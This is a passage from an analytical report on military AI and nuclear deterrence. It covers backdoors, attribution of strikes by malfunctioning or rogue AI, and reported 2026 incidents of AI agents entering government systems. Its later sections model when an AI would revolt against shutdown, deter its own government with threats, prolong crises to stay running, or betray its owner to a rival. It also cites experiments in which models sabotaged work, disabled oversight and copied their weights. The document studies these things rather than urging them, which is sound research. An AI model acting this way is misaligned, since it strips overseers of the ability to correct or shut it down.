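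If only A believes in the backdoor, B's estimate of r stays at 0.9, so A's suspicion does not directly weaken deterrence. But A may give way in a dispute it could have won, which gives B a motive to hint at a backdoor it doesn't have. A may also fire early in a crisis because it fears its AI will fail later.

If states A and B both believe that B has a backdoor that can switch off A's military AI, B has a reason to attack before A repairs the AI, and A has a reason to fire before B switches it off. Gartzke and Lindsay note that A might instead accept a worse deal, because it has learned that it is weaker than it thought.

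In a crisis, B needs less confidence in its backdoor for attacking to become the better choice. The next table shows how much confidence it needs if it could not trigger the backdoor in time after A launched its missiles.

| Chance that A strikes even if B holds back (u) | If a strike costs B 100 | If a strike costs B 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 43% |

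B would need to be nearly certain that its backdoor works before striking in peacetime, but in a crisis in which it already expects to be attacked, even a doubtful backdoor could lead it to strike first.

### What players did with a hidden advantage

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame close to these four combinations, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state facing an equally strong rival. Some teams had a cyber exploit that would probably cut off the rival's ability to launch. Others learned that the rival had such an exploit against them, and the remaining teams faced both conditions or neither.

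In the more intense of two scenarios, the rival invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. Of the teams that had only the exploit, 21% used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that had both the exploit and the vulnerability. No team without an exploit used them. The 115 teams were spread over four groups, so 21% is only about six teams.

The evidence of overconfidence is stronger. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included an attack on the rival's nuclear command system in their plans. No team faced a live opponent, and only 16% of players claimed nuclear expertise, so real cabinets might be more careful. But if they share this bias, they will be more willing to believe in their own backdoor than in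 an enemy's.

### Why nobody can reveal a backdoor or rule one out

B might prefer to use its backdoor as a threat and avoid a war. But to convince A, it would have to reveal enough for A to find the backdoor and replace the model, while a vague claim would sound like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery in 2010.

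The same thing happened to a Cold War programme called Canopy Wing, which allegedly included jamming Soviet command links and imitating commanders' voices to give false orders. Lindsay (2020), in *Digital Strangelove*, writes that the Soviets learned of the American programme from a spy in NATO and changed their communications protocols. Fear of discovery can also make an attacker act sooner. American officials told reporters in 2024 that Israel had set off the pagers when it did because it thought Hezbollah was about to find the explosives.

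A partial exception arises if A needs weeks to replace the AI on all its launchers and submarines. B could reveal the backdoor and make demands during those weeks. But A could go back on any deal once it had repaired its forces, so B would be tempted to attack while it still could.

A cannot prove that its AI has no backdoor, because a clean test shows only that the AI behaved properly in the situations the testers tried. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor and its tests would find a real one half the time. After a clean result, the chance is still about 5%. Repeating the same tests may not help, since they could miss the backdoor for the same reason each time.

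B's denial is also weak evidence, because B would deny planting a backdoor whether or not it had done so. Argentina began to suspect its Crypto AG machines after the Falklands War of 1982. According to an internal CIA history that journalists reported on in 2020, a man working for the agency persuaded the Argentines that only an older device was at risk, and they kept buying the machines.

### What the owner can do

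As with accidental faults, buying models from several suppliers makes it less likely that a state's whole force fails to fire, but more likely that at least one model launches without an order. B is unlikely to plant a backdoor that launches A's missiles at B, but a third state that wanted A and B to fight might. Schneider calls networks of many small, separate parts the most resilient to cyberattack, but also the least efficient and most expensive.

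Human crews cannot have backdoors planted in them, but an enemy can bribe or blackmail them. They are also slower than AI, and a backdoor in the AI that informs them could mislead them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that a secret loyalty could make an AI "blind" to intelligence that would incriminate the actor it favours.

Avin and Amadae point out that simple rule-based systems are easier to check than trained models. A state could keep a basic launch system that contains no trained model and is separate from its other networks. It would lose the AI's speed and judgement on those launchers, and would have to maintain old equipment and skills alongside the new. Separation is also imperfect. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, note that Stuxnet reached machines that had no connection to outside networks, and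 they suggest planning as if an intruder is already inside.

A state that trains its own model does not need a foreign supplier for it, but most states cannot afford to train a leading model. The state is also still exposed to foreign agents inside domestic companies and to chips and data from abroad. Training at home may also make it easier to plant a loyalty to a domestic faction. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch has every reason to look for loyalty to an AI company or a foreign state. A government has much less reason, however, to look for hidden loyalty to itself.

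These measures can correct B's false confidence only if B knows about them. Lindsay therefore recommends that states advertise how well their command systems would survive an attack. If A showed that some of its launchers had human crews and did not depend on the AI for orders or information, B would expect retaliation even if its backdoor worked perfectly. A would have to reveal some details of its command system to do this, but not prove that its AI has no backdoor.

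### Whether suspicion loosens launch rules

Schneider expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to put more forces on alert and to predelegate launch authority. The wargame partly supports her. Most teams with a vulnerability did not rush to use nuclear weapons, and among players whose teams had no exploit of their own, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained. But many teams (Schneider and her colleagues do not give a share) planned to predelegate or automate launches. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system, even without a nuclear strike, so a computer fault mistaken for sabotage could have started a nuclear war.

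Looser rules often add little deterrence. If B is only 50% sure of its backdoor, r is 0.45, which is still high enough to deter B in the peacetime example. Predelegation would then add a risk of unauthorized launch without preventing an attack. If B were more than 89% sure, predelegation could restore deterrence, but only if B knew about it. A cannot know how sure B is, so it might loosen its rules out of fear anyway.

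A state with a small arsenal that depends on one AI would face the most pressure to change its rules. A state with human-crewed submarines has much less reason to change them. Even the state with the small arsenal could remove some launchers from the AI's control and keep the usual locks on them, if launch orders could still get through after an attack.

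## Telling a deliberate attack from a malfunction or a rogue AI

If one of A's missiles hits a naval base in B, B does not know at first why. A's president may have ordered the strike, a part may have failed, A's AI may have fired without permission, or an outsider may have used a backdoor. B may have only hours to decide on a reply. It has to find out which system acted, whose it was, and whether that state intended the attack, a task called attribution.

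Evidence about a weapon may not reveal who fired it. On 15 November 2022, during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. The missile was a Soviet-designed air-defence type that both Russia and Ukraine used. An early news report blamed Russia, which would have meant a Russian attack on a NATO member. The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said Ukraine had probably fired it at incoming Russian missiles. If two states had bought the same AI model, it would be just as hard to tell from the model's behaviour which of them was responsible.

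Intent is usually the hardest part, because the evidence lies inside the other government and, if an AI fired, inside the AI.

### Four explanations for one strike

A strike is ordered if A's command told its forces to carry it out, whether directly or in standing instructions. It is a malfunction if a failed part, bad data or a crew's mistake caused it. It is the act of a rogue AI if the AI fired without permission even though the equipment and data were sound. It is triggered by a third party if an outsider caused it, for example through a backdoor or stolen codes. The table shows what B might expect to see in each case.

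| Explanation | Target | A's other forces | Chance of another strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Useful to A | Ready for B's reply | Depends on A's plans |
| Malfunction | Often pointless | Surprised | Low once A finds the fault |
| Rogue AI | May be useful to A | People surprised, other copies may fire too | High in similar situations |
| Third party | Useful to the third party | Surprised | Depends on the third party |

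A well-aimed shot at a valuable target used to be good evidence of an order, but it is weaker evidence if a capable AI could have picked the target itself. Surprise among A's officers is a better clue to whether the strike was ordered, but B needs good intelligence to detect it, and a president can order a strike without telling most of the armed forces.

Some cases fall between a deliberate attack and a malfunction or rogue AI. State A might know that its AI tends to escalate in a crisis and deploy it anyway to frighten state B. If the AI then attacked without orders, A would still have chosen the risk, and B could reasonably hold A more responsible than a state whose AI failed in a way no one could have foreseen.

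### What international law attributes to a state

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs, such as the army, do in their official capacity, even if an organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. A claims commission had already applied the same principle in 1929, when it held Mexico responsible for the shooting of a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire. Mexican officers acting without orders had demanded money from him and shot him when he did not pay.

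Article 7 does not mention AI, which is neither an official nor a legal person. Under the simplest reading, a military AI is equipment, so its strikes are acts of the armed forces that operate it. Under that reading, A could not escape responsibility by proving that its AI had disobeyed. If the strike broke international law, A would owe compensation even if it had not intended the strike.

B does not automatically have a right to strike back, even if A is responsible for the strike. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether an unintended strike can be one. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had specifically intended to harm American ships, which suggests that intent matters. A might also plead force majeure, arguing that an event beyond its control made it impossible to meet its obligations. That defence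 fails if A assumed the risk of the event, as it arguably did by fielding an AI it could not fully predict.

The law is less clear about a strike that an outsider triggers through a backdoor, because A's forces operate the weapon but someone else has used it. It is clearer that a state is responsible for a private company's AI only in limited cases, such as when the state directed the company's conduct or later adopted that conduct as its own.

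### What a plea of malfunction is worth

Suppose B at first thinks there is a 70% chance that A ordered the strike, and A then says it was a malfunction. Suppose also that 60% of states that ordered a strike would say this, as would 95% of states that did not intend one, whatever the cause. All figures in this example are assumed. Out of 100 such strikes, 70 are deliberate, and A blames a malfunction for 42 of them. The other 30 are unintended, and A blames a malfunction for about 28 or 29. About 60% of the strikes blamed on a malfunction are therefore deliberate, so A's claim lowers B's estimate only from 70% to about 60%.

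Evidence that is hard for a guilty state to supply changes B's estimate much more. Suppose that 80% of innocent states would open their command logs to B's inspectors, but only 10% of guilty ones could risk it or forge convincing logs. Then 24 of the 30 innocent states and 7 of the 70 guilty ones open their logs, and B's estimate of the chance of guilt falls to about 23% for a state that does so. A state that opens its logs is also pleading malfunction, so the 23% already includes the effect of the plea.

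The result depends heavily on what B believed beforehand.

| B's first estimate that A ordered the strike | After a plea alone | After A opens its logs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a quiet border) | 7% | 1% |
| 70% (a crisis) | 60% | 23% |
| 95% (the edge of war) | 92% | 70% |

Whether B should retaliate also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the probability that the attack was deliberate is 23%, retaliating makes sense only if letting a deliberate attack pass is more than about 3.4 times as bad as punishing an innocent state. At 60%, it makes sense even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

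If A refuses to open its logs, B's estimate that the attack was deliberate rises to about 91%. That is unfair to innocent states with good reasons for secrecy, and nuclear command logs are among a state's most secret records. If only 20% of innocent states would open their logs, B's estimate would fall only to about 54% if A opened its logs and rise only to about 72% if A refused.

The most convincing evidence that A did not intend its AI's attack may also be the most damaging for A to share. Logs can show that nobody sent an order, but not why the AI fired. To show why, A might have to let B run a copy of the model through the same situation many times. B could then run it through other situations too and learn when it would not retaliate, which is what B most wants to know about A's deterrent.

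### A missile in Pakistan and bombs in Belgrade

On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan announced the crash the next day, and on 11 March India said that a technical malfunction had caused it to fire the missile by accident. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong.

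Pakistan treated the launch as an accident, although it received little of the costly evidence described above. It asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own. India had first described a technical malfunction, but in August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan rejected the inquiry as inadequate. However, the two countries were not in a crisis, and a single unarmed missile was an unlikely way to start a war. In the table's terms, Pakistan probably began with a low estimate that the launch was deliberate, so India's plea of accident was enough.

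On 7 May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said that the CIA had used outdated maps and picked the wrong building. It apologized and paid $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for the embassy, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. But the Chinese government called the explanation unconvincing. The bombs had hit the building they were aimed at, and many Chinese people could not believe that such a capable military had made such a simple mistake. A state that truthfully blamed a rogue AI for an accurate strike would face the same disbelief.

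### How long it took to learn what AI agents had done in 2026

India knew at once that it had lost a missile, but in several incidents in 2026, AI companies learned only weeks later that their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had entered outside systems without authorization. The agents were not military systems, and no government is known to have taken the intrusions for an act of war. But the incidents show that an AI's owner can be slow to find out what it did.

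In June an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives most of the dates below, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays Guardian Australia's reporting, is the source for the 1 September meeting.

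| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the intrusion does not come up |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
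| 15 September | They confirm the security weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the intrusion and about another month to report it. The news then took nine days to move through the government, so Australia's leaders learned of the intrusion about three months after it happened. OpenAI called the breach unintentional and said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

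OpenAI has since become faster at disclosing intrusions. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that staff had treated the intrusion as a technical matter, and that the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, he said OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is still far too slow for a missile crisis, though a military would monitor its weapons more closely than a company monitors research agents.

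The American cases show that even the owner can be uncertain. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites in unexpected ways. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the incidents happened over the summer and that OpenAI said it had told the agencies "in recent weeks". Altman admitted that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

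Transluce, an independent AI research lab, also found a failed attempt to break into an Education Department website. The agents appeared to be OpenAI's, and the company was still investigating. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, Transluce also found suspicious activity at sites of the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but could not establish whose agents were responsible. Investigators therefore could not determine whether anyone had intended the activity.

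The American agencies mostly checked their own systems and reported no harm. The SEC said it knew of no access to nonpublic information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. According to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), a Vietnamese report, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation on 18 November into whether agents from OpenAI and other companies had entered banks' networks. If the report is right, her office was still gathering evidence, including access logs from the banks.

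The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. The recommendations include considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The federal police had opened no criminal investigation, saying they had received no formal report of a crime.

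An intrusion like the one in Australia would be more dangerous between rivals. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, it was unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but a government using it could still only ask the other to believe its account.

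### Blaming the AI falsely

A plea of malfunction can help an innocent state only because some guilty states do not make it. If B forgives every state that blames its AI, guilty states will learn to blame theirs too. Once 95% of them plead malfunction, the same share as among innocent states, B learns nothing from the plea and its estimate stays at 70%. Blaming an AI is also easier than blaming an officer, whom the government would be under pressure to punish and who may reveal what happened. The government can quietly retire a model and bring it back under another name. It could also claim that a third state had planted a backdoor in the model.

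B may even accept an explanation that it has reason to doubt. In 2022, a Russian fighter released a missile near a British plane over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, and Britain's defence secretary publicly accepted this. The BBC reported a year later that the pilot had mistaken an ambiguous instruction for permission to fire. Russia's explanation was false, but Moscow had not ordered an attack either, and accepting the explanation let both governments avoid a confrontation.

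A state may also lie by claiming that an attack its AI launched on its own was deliberate. If A admitted the truth, every rival would learn that u, the chance of an unprovoked strike, is higher than they thought. A might therefore prefer to say that it had meant to fire a warning shot. If fear of this admission led only 60% of innocent states to plead malfunction, the same share as guilty states, the plea would again not help rivals tell the two apart.

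### Strict liability or forgiveness

Under strict liability, B would hold A responsible for whatever its AI did, whether or not A intended it. Under forgiveness, B would spare A if the strike seemed unintended. The table compares strict liability with two kinds of forgiveness, using the shares above and assuming B retaliates 90% of the time when it does not excuse A. The last column assumes A's AI has a 1% chance each year of striking without an order.

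| B's rule | Retaliation after a deliberate attack | Retaliation after an unintended one | Chance of retaliation for an unintended strike within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 90% | 90% | 24% |
| Forgive any plea | 36% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Forgive only opened logs | 81% | 18% | 5% |

Strict liability deters best and gives A the strongest reason to test its AI before deploying it. It also means B does not need to work out what A intended, which B may never manage to do. But it requires B to retaliate for accidents, and A may respond to that retaliation as it would to an unprovoked attack.

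Forgiving any plea nearly removes that danger, but it weakens deterrence. This policy leaves a 36% chance of retaliation, and in the earlier model a limited threat, such as bombing a few air bases, needed a chance above 50% to deter. The chance would fall further as more guilty states learned to plead. Forgiving only states that open their logs keeps most of the deterrence and avoids about four in five of the mistaken reprisals. That advantage would shrink if guilty states got better at forging logs or innocent ones refused to open them.

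B could also demand that A pay for any damage its AI does, whatever A intended, but use force only if it is fairly sure that A ordered the strike. The law already partly supports this approach, since A owes compensation for an unlawful act even if its forces disobeyed orders, while B's right to self-defence may depend on A's intent. Having to pay compensation would give A some reason to be careful, though far less than the threat of a military reply would.

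Australia is considering a similar mixture for AI companies. Its review recommends considering an offence of "failure to prevent" harm by a company's own AI model. The offence would apply only to companies that had not taken reasonable steps, so it would not be strict liability, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the government also expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. The comparison with states is loose, because B cannot demand A's records as a regulator can demand a company's, or fine A as a court can fine a company.

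Copies of one AI share its faults, so B could reasonably forgive the first strike only if A took the model out of service. Even an innocent A might refuse, since switching off the AI during a crisis could leave A unable to defend itself.

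## Whether a military AI with its own goals can be deterred

Whether B punishes every strike or forgives some, its rule works by influencing A's government, which can test its AI more carefully or take it out of service. If A's AI hides goals of its own, a careful government may not be enough, and someone would have to deter the AI itself. A has the best chance of doing so because it runs the AI, though B might also try.

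An AI has goals in this sense if it reliably acts to bring about an outcome and changes its plans when something gets in the way. It does not need feelings or consciousness.

### What a threat needs from its target

A threat deters an AI only if the AI has goals that others can set back, perceives the threat, believes it, and has something to gain by complying. Suppose three AI systems each run part of A's forces. The first wants above all to keep running. The second wants to sink B's navy and does not care whether it exists afterwards. The third runs as 10,000 copies that share an aim and do not care which of them survive.

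The obvious threat is deletion, which could deter an AI that wants to keep running. An AI that wants to sink B's navy has reason to avoid deletion only while there are ships left to sink. A could therefore deter it from a campaign lasting months, but not from a single salvo that would sink the whole fleet in harbour. To deter the salvo, A would have to threaten the goal itself, perhaps by promising B two new ships for every one the AI sinks, though B might then put old ships in its path to get new ones. If 10,000 copies of an AI share a goal, deleting one barely affects their chance of achieving it, and even if A could delete 99%, a hundred would be left to carry on. If each copy cared only about its own survival, A could punish copies one at a time and spare any that informed on the others.

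An AI on a submarine that has been out of contact for a week cannot receive a new threat, so A would have to put the threat into the AI's training or standing orders. Even then, the AI might think it is in an exercise when it has to decide.

Making the threat believable is a bigger problem, because carrying it out also hurts A. If the AI runs A's air defences and B's bombers are on their way, deleting it would leave A's cities open to attack. All three systems could expect A to tolerate a lot of disobedience then. A backup that does not depend on the AI would make the threat more believable.

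The AI may also have nothing to gain by complying. If A will replace it next year whatever it does, obedience only postpones the loss. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this is the normal position of an AI with its own goals. The law treats it as property, and an owner who can get a system that shares 80% of their goals will not keep one that shares 40%. An AI that already expects deletion has no reason to fear further penalties, just as a murderer facing execution risks nothing more by killing again. The AI that wants to sink B's navy is also hard to reward because, if A wants peace, it cannot offer any part of what the AI wants.

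### Whether deterrence makes sense against an uncontrolled AI

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence "might not make sense" against a powerful AI outside human control. They argue that deterrence requires an adversary who perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes course to avoid punishment, and that a capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share those incentives. They expect economic sanctions, legal liability and even force to lose their effect once such an AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy.

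Generous and his colleagues make this argument in a single paragraph, without a model or an experiment. It is strongest for an AI that can copy itself, because nobody could be sure of destroying it. But such an AI might be able to weigh costs and find that nobody can impose any on it. Experiments by Payne and by Oesterheld and colleagues found that language models respond to threats to some extent, but those models were playing roles and had nothing of their own at stake.

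Generous and colleagues also point out that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious AI, and compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. They want more secrecy, but a threat deters only if the AI knows about it. A could publish the punishment and keep its detection methods secret.

The opposing view draws on bargaining theory. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that an AI whose goals conflict with those of humans might still make a deal, since most conflicts between states do not end in war. He limits this to AI of roughly human-level power and accepts that bargaining models would not apply to a far stronger AI, any more than they apply to people who step on anthills. A reader's comment on the paper's online summary, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, goes further and compares an AI disaster to a hurricane or an asteroid,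 with which nobody can negotiate. Goldstein's view conflicts less with that of Generous and colleagues than it seems to, because they have a much more powerful AI in mind.

### The price of compliance

Suppose that A's AI values achieving its aims at 100 and obeying for nothing in return at zero. If it revolts, meaning that it tries to escape A's control, it succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise suffers a penalty of 20. Revolting is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 on average, so the AI should obey if obedience brings it a secure share of its aims worth more than 16. If obedience brings it nothing, A has to rely on the penalty, which must be more than about 43 (30 ÷ 0.7) to make revolting worse than obeying.

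| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Worth of revolting if failure costs 20 | Secure share that buys obedience | Penalty needed if obedience brings nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | None needed | More than 11 |
| 30% | 16 | More than 16 | More than 43 |
| 60% | 52 | More than 52 | More than 150 |
| 90% | 88 | More than 88 | More than 900 |

A can deter a weak AI with a modest penalty. As the AI's chance of winning rises, the penalty needed to deter it grows much faster than the share A would have to give it instead. At a 90% chance, the penalty would have to be nine times everything the AI hopes to win, which fits the view that deterrence fails against a powerful AI. Giving the AI a share of 88 would hardly be better for A than losing.

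The example assumes that A can impose a penalty of 20. If the AI expects to be deleted whatever it does, a failed revolt carries no extra penalty, so revolting is worth 30 and the AI would obey only for a share above 30. A could try to give it something else to lose, such as a surrogate goal.

The AI also has to trust A to deliver the share. If it sees only an even chance that A will keep its word, a share worth 16 has to become one worth 32. A smaller share can be enough if each addition matters less to the AI than the last. For example, if the value it places on what it gets grows with the square root of the amount, 3% of everything it wants is worth about 17 to it, which is enough if it is sure A will deliver. An AI that wants a fixed amount of computing time is therefore much easier to satisfy than one that always wants more.

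### A formal model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would fight to avoid shutdown. In his model, the AI earns one unit of reward in each period until people shut it down, and the chance of shutdown is the same in every period. The AI can instead take control at a one-time loss of reward, after which nobody can shut it down. It values later rewards less than immediate ones.

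If the chance of shutdown is 1% per period and the AI values each period 1% less than the one before, cooperating is worth about 50 units and taking control is worth 99 minus the AI's losses from fighting. The AI therefore fights if those losses are below about 49. If both percentages are 10%, it fights only if the losses are below about 3.7. An AI that halves the value of each later period would not fight even with no losses and a 50% chance of shutdown per period. Saklakov concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting, because otherwise people who expect a takeover will shut it down first.

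This result depends heavily on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If it worked only half the time and failure meant deletion, it would be worth at most 49.5, and even the patient AI would do slightly better by cooperating. He also leaves out any promise or payment that people might make. If A could credibly cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1% per period, cooperating would be worth about 91, and the AI would fight only if the cost were below about 8. So A could remove most of the motive for revolt without changing the AI's goals. But A would have to restrain its use of the off-switch, which it would need if it had misjudged the AI.

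### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Goldstein builds on the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war. Two sides dispute a pot of resources, and a war gives the winner what is left of it. If the AI has a 30% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of the pot, fighting would give the AI 24% of the original pot on average and the state 56%. Any deal that gives the AI between 24% and 44% of the pot is better for both than war.

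A state and an AI may still fight if they disagree about the odds. If the state thinks the AI's chance of winning is 30%, it will offer at most 44% of what is at stake. If the AI thinks its chance is 60%, it will want at least 48%, and no deal is possible. Private information causes wars in this way, because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. Goldstein expects such disagreement to be common between people and AI, because test scores do not translate into chances of winning a war, no such war has happened, and many people may assume that an AI would never fight.

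A state knows its own military AI better than it knows a foreign army, since it can run copies through exercises and read their logs. But an AI planning a revolt would hide what it can do. It also cannot easily prove its strength, because A would fix any weakness it revealed, just as A would close a backdoor that B revealed.

Commitment problems arise when both sides know of a deal they would prefer to war but cannot trust each other to keep it. Suppose both know that the AI's chance of a successful revolt is 30% today, and that a security update next month will cut it to 5%. After the update, revolting would be worth −14 to the AI, so A would no longer need to give it anything. The AI can foresee this, so it should not rely on A's promise of a share worth 20, and it does better by revolting now. If instead an upgrade would raise the AI's chance to 60%, A would soon have to give the AI more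 than 52, rather than 16, to keep it obedient, and might prefer to delete it first.

Goldstein thinks AI will mostly gain power, as developers use more data and computing power and perhaps as AI systems improve themselves. States have attacked rivals that were growing stronger, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He thinks a bargain over an off-switch is especially difficult because the bargain itself changes who is stronger. An AI that accepts the switch can no longer hold A to the rest of the deal.

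For a state and its own AI, the commitment problem looks worse than disagreement about the odds. Better testing can narrow that disagreement, but it cannot make A keep a promise. No court would enforce a secret military agreement, and the next government could cancel it. A might keep its word to protect its reputation, since later models would learn from the public record how it had treated earlier ones. But they would not learn about promises that stayed secret.

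Goldstein also doubts that a war with AI would stay limited. States spare each other's civilians partly to protect their own. An AI may have nothing similar to protect, and its data centres may stand inside human cities, so A could hardly threaten them without threatening its own people. He revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish price lists for acts of war. A list for AI might match each human city with a cluster of computers that people would destroy if the AI destroyed that city.

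### Trade as something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems something they would lose in a war. In their starting game, people and AI can each attack the other or hold back. For people, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People hold back | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

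Attacking is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. A contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other would be useless, because the destroyed side could not sue. But they could make many small trades, such as computing power for medical cures, and each side would then lose future trade by attacking. An AI that owned property could also be threatened with fines.

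If trade adds more than 2,000 to what each side gets from peace, holding back becomes the best reply to an opponent who holds back. A side that expects an attack will still attack, since attacking then gets it 1,000 and holding back gets it zero. Trade worth 100 a year would have to last more than twenty years to make peace the better choice.

A military AI would have trouble meeting that condition if its state replaced it every few years. It also has less to trade than a civilian AI, since its state wants obedience from it rather than goods. Salib and Goldstein wrote about AI in the economy at large, and they limit their argument to systems of moderate power, because people can control a weaker AI and a much stronger one may need nothing from them. They acknowledge that different starting payoffs could change some of their results.

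### An AI that deters its own government

An AI might also use deterrence to keep its government from shutting it down. Governments meet all four conditions for deterrence, since they have plenty to lose, can understand a threat and would gain by avoiding the threatened harm. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a superintelligent AI could gain bargaining power by hacking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information. They also quote a suggestion that it could send its code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. Gaining bargaining power would be easier for a military AI, which may already control weapons and handle secrets.

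The earlier formula applies with the roles changed. Let G be what A gains by shutting the AI down, D the damage the AI could do, r the chance that it does this damage if A tries to shut it down, and u the chance that it does so if A leaves it alone. The AI deters A if (r − u) × D is greater than G. If G is 10, D is 100, r is 0.3 and u is 0.05, then (r − u) × D is 25, which is greater than G, so A leaves the AI running.

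The AI would have trouble giving A credible assurance. To make a threat, it has to reveal that it has goals of its own, which would raise A's estimate of u. If u rose to 0.25, the result would be only 5, and A should shut the AI down. The risk of leaving it alone also builds up over time. A 5% chance each year becomes about 40% over ten years, which is more than the 30% risk of shutting it down now. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects people to shut it down, so both may have a reason to strike first even if they would rather cooperate.

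An AI may therefore do better by resisting in secret. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight, or copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers. The experimenters set up the conflict, so the results are evidence that models can protect a goal, but they don't show how often a deployed model would have such a goal.

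The AI may not have to make a threat to avoid being switched off. If it runs A's air defences while B's bombers are in the air, A cannot safely switch it off. An AI that aims to keep running would be least likely to be switched off during a crisis, so it would have a reason to prolong crises. A can remove much of this protection by keeping launchers and air defences that people can run without the AI. Locks that only the president can open would reduce r.

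### A rival that bargains with the AI

B could try to deter A's AI without going through A's government. If B threatened to destroy the data centres where the AI runs, an AI that wanted above all to survive might hold its fire even if A's president ordered a launch. The threat would not stop the AI that wanted to sink B's navy, unless B carried it out before the AI could fire.

B could also offer A's AI a reward for betraying A. Suppose that A gives its AI a secure share worth 20, and that B offers it 60 to stand down during B's attack. If the betrayal succeeds with probability 0.7 and failure leaves the AI with −20, betraying A has an expected value of 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36, provided that B keeps its promise. The AI should accept if it thinks the chance of B doing so is above about 62%. A could raise the AI's share above 36, but B could then raise its offer. An AI that obeys A only for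 its share would accept a large enough credible offer, whereas an AI that shares A's aims would refuse.

B would also have trouble keeping such a bargain, because after the war it would have little reason to trust an AI that had betrayed its last owner and good reason to delete it. B could reward the AI in advance by running a copy of it on B's computers, but B would then control that copy.

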